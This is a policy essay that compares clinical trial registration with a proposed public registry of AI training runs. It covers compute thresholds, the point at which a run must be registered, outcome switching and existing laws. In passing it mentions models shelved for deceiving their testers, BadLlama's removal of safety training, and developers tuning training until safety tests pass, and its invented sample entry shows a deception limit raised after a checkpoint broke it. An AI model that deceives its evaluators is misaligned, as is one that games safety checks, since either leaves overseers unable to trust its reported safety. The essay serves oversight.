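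Before a large run, AI developers train many smaller models to compare data, designs and settings, which is their equivalent of phase 1 trials. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that most of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of models it released. A registry could not usefully list every experiment, but the cut-off would determine how much of a developer's work went unregistered. No regulator reviews these small runs in advance as the FDA reviews phase 1 trials, so outsiders would know nothing about runs below the cut-off.

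### Fixed compute thresholds

The two best-known compute thresholds are 10²⁵ FLOP, which the European Union's AI Act uses, and 10²⁶ FLOP, which appears in several American measures. By the rule of thumb for pretraining, a model with 100 billion weights reaches 10²⁵ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. A model that uses a trillion weights for each token reaches 10²⁶ FLOP after the same number of tokens.

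Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains why governments use training compute as a proxy. Regulating dangerous abilities would be more direct, but developers often discover these only after training or even after release, whereas they can estimate compute beforehand. Runs near the threshold are also so expensive that the rule affects only a few companies, which can afford to comply. Belfield puts GPT-4, released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the European threshold and below the American one.

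The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold has little scientific basis. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that no research identifies it as the point where models become especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of the California bill they discuss, which was vetoed in 2024, chose the figure to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

OpenAI's next important release, in September 2024, did not fit that plan. It included o1, trained by reinforcement learning to reason through a problem before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that o1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, yet could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics. A few months later o3-mini, another small model, matched the full-size o1 in those subjects. Such models also do better when they use more computation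 to answer a question, which a threshold on training compute does not count.

Reinforcement learning also makes the training total harder to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that pretraining was once thought to account for about 99 per cent of a model's training compute, but that by 2025 industry observers put the post-training share at 10 to 20 per cent and many expected it to rise. If a model used 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total and post-training took 1 per cent, pretraining alone would cross the 10²⁶ threshold. If post-training took 20 per cent, pretraining would use 8.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and post-training 2.2 × 10²⁵, and neither would cross it. A rule that measured each job separately would then miss the model, so a registry would have to add up all the compute that went into a model's weights.

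Even then, people could disagree about what to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computation spent generating artificial training data or trying a new technique that brought no improvement. They also ask how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. Each question has a workable answer, but states might choose different ones, and a developer could pick whichever method kept its total below the threshold.

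A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as training methods improve. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given standard halves every eight to nine months, which means it falls tenfold in 27 to 30 months. If the trend held, a developer could by then reproduce the abilities of a 10²⁶ FLOP model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and would not have to register the run under a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. Falling prices meanwhile let more companies exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, so the rule would also cover models that are no longer at the frontier.

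McKernon and colleagues propose requiring registration when a model meets any one of several thresholds. Their example thresholds are 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, 10¹⁴ training tokens, and 10¹² active weights. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10¹⁴ tokens would use about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the compute threshold, but it would still need to be registered because of its token count. They suggest a much lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on data from high-risk fields, such as biological sequences or cyber-attacks, or shown to make dangerous work in those fields easier.

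Fine-tuning, a short further stage of training on selected examples, is harder to cover. McKernon and colleagues describe BadLlama, which researchers made by undoing the safety training of Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published. Such a change can matter a great deal but need very little compute, so a registry that counted only the new compute would miss it. If the registry also counted the original model's compute, a student who adjusted a large published model on a rented computer would have to register. One compromise would be to count the original compute only when the same company trained the original model, and to rely on the lower thresholds for high-risk fields to catch fine-tuning by others.

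### Release as a condition of registration

Some proposals would miss abandoned models at any compute threshold. McKernon and colleagues, for example, would require registration only before a developer gives the public access to a model. They acknowledge that earlier registration would give regulators more warning, and that a model can cause harm before release through theft or loss of control during testing. They chose release because information about a finished model is more reliable, and because developers would resent registering experiments they never meant to deploy. In the longer term, they want governments to have insight into models during development, as trial registries provide for drugs.

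Hadfield's *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) would also require registration from developers who want to deploy a model in the country. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, which would give foreign companies a strong reason to comply. This resembles the US link in trial law, but it gives a government no power over a foreign model that never enters its market.

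Distillation, in which a developer trains a large "teacher" model and then trains a smaller "student" on its answers, would widen the gap left by registering only released models. Suppose the teacher takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and stays inside the company, while the student takes 10²⁴ and goes on sale. If only released models above 10²⁶ FLOP had to be registered, neither would appear in the registry. To reveal abandoned models, a registry has to require registration at the start of training, before anyone has decided on a release.

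### Thresholds that move with the frontier

In 2023 Hadfield and two colleagues suggested setting a threshold just above the largest model then available, GPT-4, and moving it over time. Hadfield explains that they meant it to mark the point beyond which governments knew little about the technology, not the point where danger began. Belfield likewise expects thresholds to rise, so that they affect only a few systems.

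A regulator could make the adjustment automatic by requiring registration of any run that used at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run registered in the previous year. It would announce the threshold each January so that developers knew it before starting a run. Hiding a record-breaking run would not exempt anyone else's, because only registered runs would raise the threshold. However, a developer that registered an enormous run would raise the threshold for all its rivals.

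Such a formula would keep the number of entries manageable, but it could also leave out runs that still mattered. Belfield describes an estimate that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP might be possible by 2030. A tenth of that is 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, so a developer could use almost 1,000 times the compute of GPT-4 without registering. Improved training methods would make that run more capable than expected for its size, yet the formula would exempt it.

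The moving threshold would also make entries from different years hard to compare. Researchers studying how often a training method produced deceptive models would find runs of a given size in one year's records but not in the next. A threshold that rose rarely and never exempted runs above a fixed size would serve them better than one that closely followed the size of the largest model.

### Capability triggers

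Another approach would require registration when a model showed a dangerous ability, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon. This would cover a small model that was unusually capable and exempt a large one that was not. McKernon and colleagues favored this approach in the long run, but they judged in 2024 that the available evaluations were inadequate.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that if discovering a dangerous ability triggered legal duties, a developer could avoid them by not testing for such abilities. The company that tested most carefully would face the most duties. They add that dangerous abilities are hard to identify during training, when a model's abilities are still changing.

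A capability trigger has a more basic problem for a registry of abandoned models, because it makes registration depend on a run's result, which trial registration avoids. Developers would register the runs that produced powerful models and leave out those that failed, recreating the file-drawer problem. The trigger could still extend a registry of large runs to some small ones, just as a trial must be registered whenever it meets the legal test. A developer would have to register a 10²⁴ FLOP run, for example, if a later evaluation showed dangerous abilities. This late entry would reveal the model but could not prove that the developer had reported similar runs.

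### Covering the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of particular models. Their illustrative wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. They expect such a threshold to need changing less often than one based on compute, because frontier companies change more slowly than their models.

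They contrast AI with medicine. Drug law attaches most duties to a product, which suits drug development because it is slow and changes little from year to year. They think AI companies are more like banks, whose products change quickly and whose internal failures can spread from one activity to another. Under their plan, a covered developer would report at regular intervals on major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or using. The reports would cover even an abandoned model kept on the company's servers, and nobody would have to decide when a modified model became a new one.

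A company might divide its spending among several subsidiaries to keep each one under $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, including the common-control tests of banking law. With so few firms at the frontier, they think, an attempt to split one would be obvious. They are more concerned that dangerous abilities could spread to firms well behind the frontier. A developer spending $900 million would have no obligations under their example threshold, whatever it trained.

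Their plan would also leave outsiders without a list of runs. Turner and colleagues could find the missing antidepressant trials only because the FDA had a record of each one. If a company reports the dangerous tendencies it has discovered, readers learn about some bad results but not how many runs the company tried or how many turned out well. Such reports can warn the public about a particular model, but they aren't enough to estimate how often a method goes wrong.

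A registry could combine the two approaches, and Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves consider rules with both a spending test and a compute test. The registry could use spending to identify the main developers and require them to register every run above a fairly low threshold, perhaps 10²⁵ FLOP. Other developers would register only runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or above a lower limit in high-risk fields. This would exclude most small experiments but still record a 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP run that one of the main developers abandoned.

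### What counts as one run

A registry of training runs has to define what counts as one run, because a run can restart or branch partway through. A clinical trial's protocol already sets its boundaries. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, each trial has one sponsor, and a single record covers all its sites and treatment groups, so Study 329, with 12 centres and three groups, would need only one entry. A trial that the sponsor stops early is still a trial and has a completion date.

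A hypothetical project shows how much depends on that definition. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, and a developer does the following:

- three test runs of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP each
- a pretraining run that fails after 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP
- a restart with fresh weights that uses 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and succeeds
- two post-training branches from that model, using 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP each

| What the registry counts | Records | Compute recorded | What readers would miss |
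|---|---|---|---|
| Each run above the threshold | 4 | 8.5 × 10²⁶ | The three test runs |
| Each finished model | 2 | 7 × 10²⁶, counting shared pretraining once | The test runs and the failed start |
| The whole project | 1 | 9.1 × 10²⁶ | The separate result of each run |

Counting finished models is the worst choice for this purpose because it omits the failed start, the kind of event the registry should reveal. Counting projects gives the fullest total but can hide failures within a successful project. If a company sold one post-trained branch and shelved the other for deceiving its testers, the project would have a single entry for a released model. Similarly, a registry that counted drugs would have listed the 12 antidepressants in Turner's study as successes and omitted the 36 trials that were not positive.

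Counting runs avoids this, but it gives developers a reason to split one run into pieces. They could stop the 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP run every 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and call each part a separate job. The registry would therefore have to add the compute from every earlier job whose weights the new job inherited. It would also have to treat a job that resumes from a checkpoint after a hardware failure as part of the original run. A restart with fresh weights would get a new entry, and so would each branch trained for a different purpose if its accumulated compute exceeded the threshold.

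Registration would produce many entries if a company made dozens of small variants from one large model. McKernon and colleagues would reduce the burden by grouping models into families. A developer would file a full new entry when a model exceeded the most capable member of its family by a set margin, such as 20 per cent more compute. Otherwise, it would report only the new version's name. They recognise that companies would want to put all their models in one family, so they would hold every member to the strictest requirements that applied to any of them.

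The 20 per cent rule would not work well for abandoned models. Each branch in the example took 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so neither exceeds the other, and the second would be listed only by name even if its behaviour were much worse. Giving each large run and branch its own entry under a shared project number would link the entries without merging their results. The project record could also give the number of smaller test runs and their total compute, like the short phase 1 record that O'Rourke suggested. In the example, this would be one line covering three runs and 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

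## What to record before a run starts, and when

A developer that must register a run needs a deadline and a form to fill in. Medicine has two competing deadlines for registering a trial and a standard list of items to enter. It also has two decades of evidence on how often investigators change those items after a trial starts.

### The deadline

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a sponsor has 21 days after the first participant enrols to register a trial. The journal editors want the trial registered by the time that participant enrols, so anyone who hopes to publish in a leading journal has to meet the earlier deadline. According to the National Library of Medicine, people enrol when they agree to take part after the informed consent process, so screening someone for eligibility does not count as enrolment.

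The three weeks matter little in most trials. Patients join over many months, and if the investigators don't know who is getting the drug, they cannot compare the groups until the end. The delay could matter in a short trial that recruits quickly, because much of the data may exist by the time the entry is due.

A 21-day grace period could let a developer finish most of a large training run before registering it. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each performing 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they perform 5 × 10¹⁹ a second, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 2 million seconds, or about 23 days. The developer could complete nine-tenths of the run before its entry was due. Its engineers would also know from the loss how the run was going, so they could stop a disappointing run on day 20 and never register it.

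The journal editors' rule therefore suits training runs better than the legal one. The duty to register would also have to depend on planned compute. If it depended on compute already used, a run planned at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and stopped at 5 × 10²⁵ would never have to be registered under a 10²⁶ threshold. A developer that decided to extend a smaller run past the threshold would register before the extension began.

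A trial clearly starts when the first participant consents, but a training run has no such obvious starting point. A company could call the first two weeks a test and register only if the test went well. To prevent this, the registry could define the start as the first update to any weights that the developer may carry into the main run. Developers would then have to register some runs that a software fault ended within hours, but closing such an entry would take one line.

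Post-training needs its own registration deadline. When pretraining begins, the developer may not know how it will post-train the model, because that depends on how the base model turns out and on methods that engineers are still developing. A full plan filed at the start would be mostly guesswork, so the developer could file a separate, linked entry before each post-training branch that the registry covers.

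### What a trial entry contains

The World Health Organization has lengthened its minimum list of items to register for a clinical trial from 20 to 24. Some items identify the trial, including its registration number and date, sponsors, funding sources, titles, and contacts for the public and for scientists. Others describe the countries where it recruits, the condition, the treatments, who may join, the type of study, the date of first enrolment, the planned number of participants and the recruitment status. The list also includes the primary outcomes and the main secondary ones. The four later additions cover ethics review, the completion date, a summary of results, and whether the sponsor will share data on individual participants.

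Much of this list carries over to training runs. A run has an owner, a start date and a status, and planned compute could replace the planned number of participants. The treatment corresponds to the training method, and the condition to the model's purpose. The primary outcome is the hardest item to translate, and it has also caused the most trouble in medicine.

Sponsors may revise an entry, and they must update some items quickly. According to Florida State University's *Clinical Trial Registration Data Elements*, a sponsor that registered before anyone had enrolled has 30 days after the first enrolment to update the start date. Trials sometimes change for good reasons, such as slow recruitment or a better way of measuring a symptom. ClinicalTrials.gov therefore keeps the old versions of each entry public.

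Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, downloaded every version of the registry entries for 1,746 randomised trials that German university medical centres completed between 2009 and 2017. In 393 of them, or 23 per cent, the investigators changed a primary outcome in the registry after the trial began. The change was major in 142 trials, meaning they added or dropped a primary outcome or swapped it with a secondary one. In 49 trials a major change came between completion and publication, when the investigators could have known the results, and in 36 it came after publication.

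The team then compared the entries with the published papers for a random sample of 292 trials. In 41 of these, the paper matched the latest version of the entry, and only the older versions showed that the outcome had changed. Counting changes of every kind, 161 of the 292 trials had changed a primary outcome at some point, and two of the 161 papers disclosed the change.

Many of these changes were small, such as measuring an outcome at 48 hours instead of 24. The study covered only one country, and the reviewers agreed only moderately when they first compared papers with entries, partly because some papers didn't make clear which outcome was primary. But the 41 trials show why a registry of training runs would need to keep every version of an entry. Otherwise, a developer could overwrite its plan to match the result.

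### Outcome switching

Outcome switching means reporting a different measure of success from the planned one without telling the reader. Turner's team found it in the antidepressant articles. Registry entries let other researchers look for it without the FDA's files.

In an early study from 2009, Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues examined 323 randomised trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology that 40 often-cited journals had published in 2008. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, 28 per cent of the trials were unregistered, 14 per cent were registered after they ended, and 12 per cent were registered without a clear primary outcome, although the journal editors' registration policy was by then three years old. Of the 147 adequately registered trials, 46 (31 per cent) had a published primary outcome that differed from the registered one.

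The team could judge the effect of the difference in 23 of the 46 trials, and in 19 of those it favoured a statistically significant result. If switching were equally likely to help or hurt a result, a split of 19 or more out of 23 in that direction would occur by chance about once in 770 times. The sample is small, but the direction is hard to explain by clerical error.

Later studies found similar rates. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, a 2015 review of earlier work, found that the median share of trials with a mismatch in the primary outcome was 31 per cent, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 17 to 45 per cent. The problem has persisted despite registration. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, a 2024 study of gastroenterology trials, found mismatches in 76 out of 285 trials, or 27 per cent, most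 commonly in the time of measurement.

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, tested whether journals would correct misreported trial outcomes. They compared all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015 with each trial's protocol or its registry entry from before the trial began. All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, a reporting standard that allows investigators to change an outcome if they declare and explain the change, and the team counted declared changes as correct.

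The papers correctly reported 76 per cent of the planned primary outcomes and 55 per cent of the planned secondary outcomes. They also contained 365 new outcomes that the investigators had not declared as new, more than five per trial. The team sent the journals letters about 58 of the 67 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all the letters they received, and editors at the *New England Journal* replied that they used their own judgement about which outcomes to report.

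The figure of 58 out of 67 includes trials whose only fault was an undeclared secondary outcome, so it overstates how often a trial's main result was in doubt. Thirteen trials, or 19 per cent, left out at least one planned primary outcome. Each trial took between one and seven hours to check, largely because the plans and papers described outcomes in free text.

Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, report a higher figure, but for a different problem. They compared the results that sponsors had posted in the registry with the results in the paper, and found at least one discrepancy in 74 per cent of 94 phase 3 trials from high-impact journals. They did not look at the original plan, and their 74 per cent includes items they could not compare because the two sources used different formats. Twenty trials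 disagreed on the primary outcome, but 19 of those used the same measure with different numbers, and only one reported a different measure. The study is evidence of careless reporting, which is a problem for outcome reports, but it provides little evidence about switching.

Vague entries make outcome switching impossible to detect. According to *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration*, a 2018 study, 109 of 413 trials published primary outcomes that differed from those first registered. Another 55 had described theirs too loosely to compare. If an entry lists only "depression" as the outcome, the investigators can still choose among several scales and measurement dates. A developer that promised only to test for "coding ability" would have at least as much freedom.

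### What a run could state in advance

Unlike a phase 3 trial, a large training run usually does not test a hypothesis. The developer wants a better model than its last one and decides afterwards whether the new one is good enough. The developer can still record several things beforehand that would be awkward to change later.

Planned compute is the easiest item to record, because the developer has to reserve the chips beforehand. If a run stops at 20 per cent of its planned compute, readers can tell that something changed, even without an explanation.

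A company could state a run's purpose by choosing from a short list: a model for public release, a model for its own staff, a teacher for smaller models, or an experiment with a new method. Without such a statement, it could describe any failed product as an experiment. The categories would have to be broad, because a company may change its mind and sell a model it first built for its staff.

The entry would list each planned evaluation, with the test's version, the settings, the number of attempts and the checkpoint to be tested. These details can matter more than the choice of test. A model that solves a type of problem on 30 per cent of its attempts has an 83 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. A developer that planned to report single attempts and then reported the best of five would have switched outcomes, as the term is used in clinical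 trials, even though the name of the test stayed the same.

Tests go out of date quickly, and a developer may discover halfway through a run that models already score almost full marks on the ones it listed. Other tests, especially for new kinds of misconduct, may not exist when the run begins. The registry would have to let developers add and replace tests, provided they declare each change and give a reason, as CONSORT requires for trials. If an outside evaluator keeps its questions secret, the developer could list the evaluator's name and the subject it tests.

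Before a run starts, the developer could record which results would stop it. In many large trials, the protocol says in advance what evidence of harm or futility would justify stopping, and a committee independent of the investigators looks at the data partway through. A developer could name the loss at which it would give up, the rate of deceptive behaviour it would not accept, or the kind of security breach that would halt training. If it later stopped for one of those reasons, readers would have grounds to believe its explanation, and if it passed one of its limits and continued, they would know. The weakness is that developers set their own limits, so a cautious company with strict limits might look worse than a rival with loose ones or none.

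**A predicted loss.** This is the nearest thing a run has to a hypothesis. Developers can forecast it from their smaller test runs, because the loss usually falls along a smooth curve as compute rises:

loss ≈ floor + a × compute^(−b)

The floor is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and a and b describe how quickly the model approaches it. Suppose three small runs of 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP end with losses of 2.400, 2.166 and 2.001. The first tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by 0.234 and the next cut it by 0.165, about 0.71 times as much. If each further tenfold increase also brings 0.71 times the previous gain, the curve is

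loss ≈ 1.6 + 0.8 × (compute ÷ 10²²)^(−0.15)

and a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP should end at about 1.77.

The forecast is useful because a small miss in loss means a lot of wasted compute. A final loss of 1.82 looks close to a forecast of 1.77, but on this curve a run of only 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP should have reached 1.82, and the developer would have used more than five times that. Someone who saw both the forecast and the final loss could tell a run that failed technically from one that the company dropped for commercial reasons.

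OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of its own code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The company also registered a forecast of GPT-4's score on a coding test before training had finished. But it registered the forecast internally and published it together with the result, so outsiders had to trust the company about the timing. A public or government registry would date such forecasts independently.

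A predicted loss has limits as a primary outcome. It depends on the test text and on how the developer splits that text into tokens, so two companies' figures are not comparable. A developer could also choose an easy target, and post-training has no forecast as well established as this one. Most importantly, the loss measures only how well a model predicts text, so GPT-6.1 Astra might have hit its predicted loss and still behaved deceptively.

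### Preregistration in machine learning

Researchers have tried preregistering ordinary machine learning studies, which means writing down their plans in advance. The usual safeguard against flattering results in these studies is to divide the data into three parts. The researcher trains versions of a model on the training set, compares them on the validation set, and tests the chosen version once on an unused test set. If the researcher checks the test set, adjusts the model and checks again, the score no longer shows how well the model will do on new data.

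Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* that this safeguard is not enough, because researchers can also choose the problem to suit the result. Their example comes from earlier work on predicting how widely social media posts spread. A model that predicted whether a post would get at least ten re-posts was right almost 100 per cent of the time, since very few posts do. The same type of model, used on the same data to predict the number of re-posts, explained about 35 per cent of the variation, and a researcher could publish either figure.

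One proposal is a two-part form. Before any training, the researcher states the question, the outcome, the data, the measure of success and the methods to compare against. Before testing, the researcher describes the finished model, says whether anyone has already used the test data, and lists any departures from the first part.

Six PhD students tried the registration form, each with 90 minutes to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Five of them saw clear value in it. Several had to be reminded to commit to one approach, and the researchers thought some would otherwise have tried two and kept the one that scored better. One student registered a method for filling in missing answers and came to prefer another during training, but kept to the registered method.

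The interviews afterwards were less encouraging. Asked what they would do if the test score was lower than expected, three of the six described going back to the test data, which would bias the result unless they fully reported doing so. Two thought they should be able to keep revising their registration. There was no comparison group working without the form, and a student exercise is very different from a frontier run, but the interviews suggest that people can fill in such a form correctly without understanding the rule it is meant to enforce.

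NeurIPS took the idea further in workshops in 2020 and 2021. Researchers submitted proposals without results, and reviewers judged the question and the method before the researchers ran the experiments. Because reviewers had no results to see, they could not prefer favourable ones. This removes publication bias at acceptance, but only for researchers who want to publish.

The two-part form suits training runs well because it matches the division between pretraining and post-training. A registry should also include an equivalent of the question about test data. Developers run safety evaluations on many checkpoints, and if they keep adjusting the training until the model passes, the final pass is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. An entry could separate the tests the developer will use to steer training from those it will hold back until the end.

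### What existing schemes would record

Governments and researchers have already designed several schemes for reporting on large models. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposes a registry to identify who is training the most advanced models. Developers would have a legal duty to register, but the proposal sets no date for doing so, and the duty would be enforced by a ban on deploying or using unregistered models. Hadfield's 2026 article leaves open whether businesses should have to check registration when they run a model purely for their own purposes.

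*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers tell governments about "current and upcoming training runs", including the planned design, compute, data and reward functions. Reporting could be voluntary or required by law. The paper leaves open whether the timing of reports should depend on a date or on a level of capability or risk.

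The US government came close to a reporting duty based on training. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report planned and current training of very large models, who held the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. According to McKernon and colleagues, a rule the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 would have required quarterly reports on that quarter's activities and those projected for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

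The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 relies mainly on a report that the developer publishes when it releases a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, mostly follows California's approach.

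| Scheme | Trigger | Moment | Contents | Who sees it | Would an abandoned model appear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and colleagues, 2023 | Size and capability slightly above GPT-4 | Not stated | Size, training methods, data, known capabilities | Government | Unclear, since the ban covers only models in use |
| Hadfield, 2026 | Plan to deploy a frontier model in the country | Before deployment | Compute, data, number of weights, tests, known risks | Government | No |
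| McKernon and colleagues, 2024 | Any of several size or risk thresholds | Before public deployment, then two updates a year | As above, plus design, hardware, security and monitoring | Mainly government | No |
| Kolt and colleagues, 2024 | Development of a frontier model | Left open | Current and upcoming runs, evaluations, incidents, safeguards | Government, with safety matters shared more widely | Yes, if reports came before or during training |
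| US Order 14110, revoked | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for mainly biological data | Ongoing, with quarterly reports proposed | Planned and current training, security, weights, red-team results | Government | Yes |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to | Evidence that the model meets the threshold | European Commission, which publishes a list of models | Possibly |
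| California law | 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties for large companies | At or before release, and after incidents | Uses, limits and, from large companies, risk assessments | Public, with some reports to the state only | Only through internal use or an incident |
| New York law | Similar to California's | Similar, with 72 hours to report an incident | Similar to California's | Public and the state | Mainly through an incident |

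A scheme triggered by deployment could still record an abandoned model if the developer had registered it for a release that never happened. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release in October 2026. Under a rule that allowed registration at any time before deployment, the company could have waited until the day before the launch, and the model would have left no entry. A rule requiring 60 days' notice would have recorded it, but would still miss any model dropped before the notice was due.

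California's law also covers some unreleased models. It requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and to report serious safety incidents. These requirements would cover a model that a company kept for its staff and found dangerous, but not a run stopped halfway because the loss was too high.

The European duty is harder to classify. It can begin before training ends, since a developer that reserves enough chips for 10²⁵ FLOP already knows the model will reach the threshold. But the Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market, so a company that trained a model with no plan to sell it in Europe could argue that it was not yet a provider. If the company had notified the Commission and then dropped the model, there would be a record that the model existed, but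 the company would not have to report how it turned out.

The revoked American order would have done the most to reveal abandoned runs. The government would have received a six-month forecast and then a report of each quarter's activity, so it could have compared them and asked about any run that had disappeared. The order also paired planned training with test results. But it required no final report on a dropped run, and because the reports went to the government, nobody else could have counted the missing runs.

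McKernon and colleagues consider such quarterly reports too burdensome and prefer two updates a year. A 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP run on the 100,000 chips in the earlier example would take about 69 days, so it could begin and end between two updates. A single entry filed before the run starts would record it with less paperwork than either schedule.

Trial registries also have a way to handle their objection that early information is unreliable. ClinicalTrials.gov labels the number of participants as an estimate until the trial ends, when the sponsor enters the actual number. A registry of training runs could do the same for compute. McKernon and colleagues already favour oversight during development in the long term, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about cost and timing.

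### A sample entry

The entry below is for Heron, an invented model from an invented company, Larkmoor AI. The company files the first part before pretraining and the second before post-training.

| Item | Filed 22 February 2027, before pretraining | Filed 24 May 2027, before post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Registration number | TR-2027-0041-A | TR-2027-0041-B, linked to A |
| Developer | Larkmoor AI, with a named contact | Unchanged |
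| Purpose | Model for public release | Unchanged |
| Earlier test runs | Five runs, 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total | None added |
| Start and expected end | 1 March to 9 May 2027 | 1 June to 15 July 2027 |
| Planned compute | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP (2 trillion active weights, 25 trillion tokens) | 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for an accumulated total of 4 × 10²⁶ |
| Method | Next-token prediction on text and code | Reinforcement learning on programming tasks and on human preferences |
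| Access during training | No tools and no network | Code tools on isolated machines |
| Forecast | Final loss of 1.77, between 1.75 and 1.79, on a fixed set of unseen text | 60 to 70 per cent of a named set of programming tasks solved, one attempt each |
| Tests used to steer training | Loss on the validation text | Programming tasks, and a deception test with 500 scenarios |
| Tests held back until the end | Three named tests of mathematics and science | Cyberattack and biology evaluations by an outside body, and 1,000 tasks that check whether the model exceeds its permissions |
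| Results that would stop the run | Loss more than 0.05 above the forecast curve for three days | Any connection to an outside network, or deception in more than 5 per cent of scenarios at two successive checkpoints |

The registry would keep the following log beneath the entry, with each earlier version open to anyone allowed to see the current one.

| Date | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
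| 22 February 2027 | Part A filed | – |
| 3 April 2027 | Expected end of pretraining moved from 9 May to 14 May | Hardware failure; run resumed from a checkpoint |
| 24 May 2027 | Part B filed | – |
| 20 June 2027 | One mathematics test replaced, after the company had seen the base model's score | Test questions found in the training data |
| 2 July 2027 | Deception limit raised from 5 to 8 per cent, after a checkpoint had scored 6 per cent | "Revised internal threshold" |

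## Reporting the outcome when a model is abandoned

An entry filed before a run begins proves that the run existed and records what the developer planned, but not how the run ended. The nearest precedent in medicine is the duty to report trials of drugs that never won approval, but American law allows exceptions that a registry of training runs shouldn't copy.

### Trials of products that were never approved

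The 2007 statute required sponsors to report results only for trials of products that the FDA had approved for at least one use. Congress gave the Department of Health and Human Services until September 2010 to decide by regulation whether to add unapproved products, but the department issued the regulation six years late. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a sponsor must now report results for an applicable trial of an unapproved product if the primary completion date falls on or after 18 January 2017.

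*Trial Reporting in ClinicalTrials.gov* (Zarin, Tse and colleagues, 2016) gives the reasons for the change. Ethics committees and potential volunteers can judge the risk of a new trial better if they know how earlier ones went, and doctors can learn something about related drugs already on sale. Lorcainide's trial would have helped doctors in this way if it had been published.

The standard deadline is one year after primary completion. A sponsor can postpone it by certifying, before the year is up, that it intends to continue developing the product and is seeking approval or may do so at some future date. The results then fall due 30 days after the earlier of two events:

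- the FDA approves the product for a use that the trial studied
- the company withdraws its application and does not resubmit it for at least 210 days

If neither happens, the results are due two years after the sponsor submitted the certificate. Zarin and colleagues give the limit as three years after primary completion, but a sponsor gets nearly that long only if it certifies just before the first year is up. If a trial reaches primary completion on 1 March 2027, a sponsor that certifies on 1 September 2027 has until 1 September 2029, but one that waits until 28 February 2028 has until 28 February 2030. The National Institutes of Health can also grant extensions for good cause, and a sponsor may ask for more than one.

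Neither event applies when a company drops a drug before applying for approval. The company could certify in February 2028 while intending to continue, abandon the drug in April, and still keep the results private until February 2030. An FDA refusal ends the delay for a new use of an approved product, but not for a product that has never been approved. A rule for training runs that allowed similar delays should therefore end them when the developer decides to abandon the model.

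The Final Rule also caused a dispute about older trials. The department announced in the rule's preamble that it would judge a product's approval status as of the trial's primary completion date. Companies usually finish their trials before the FDA approves a drug, so this reading exempted many trials completed between 2007 and January 2017, even if the drug later went on sale. The journalist Charles Seife and the former FDA official Peter Lurie sued. One of Seife's examples was a trial of eteplirsen, a drug for a rare muscle disease that cost $300,000 to $500,000 a year. The FDA's review team had judged the trial flawed and recommended against approving the drug.

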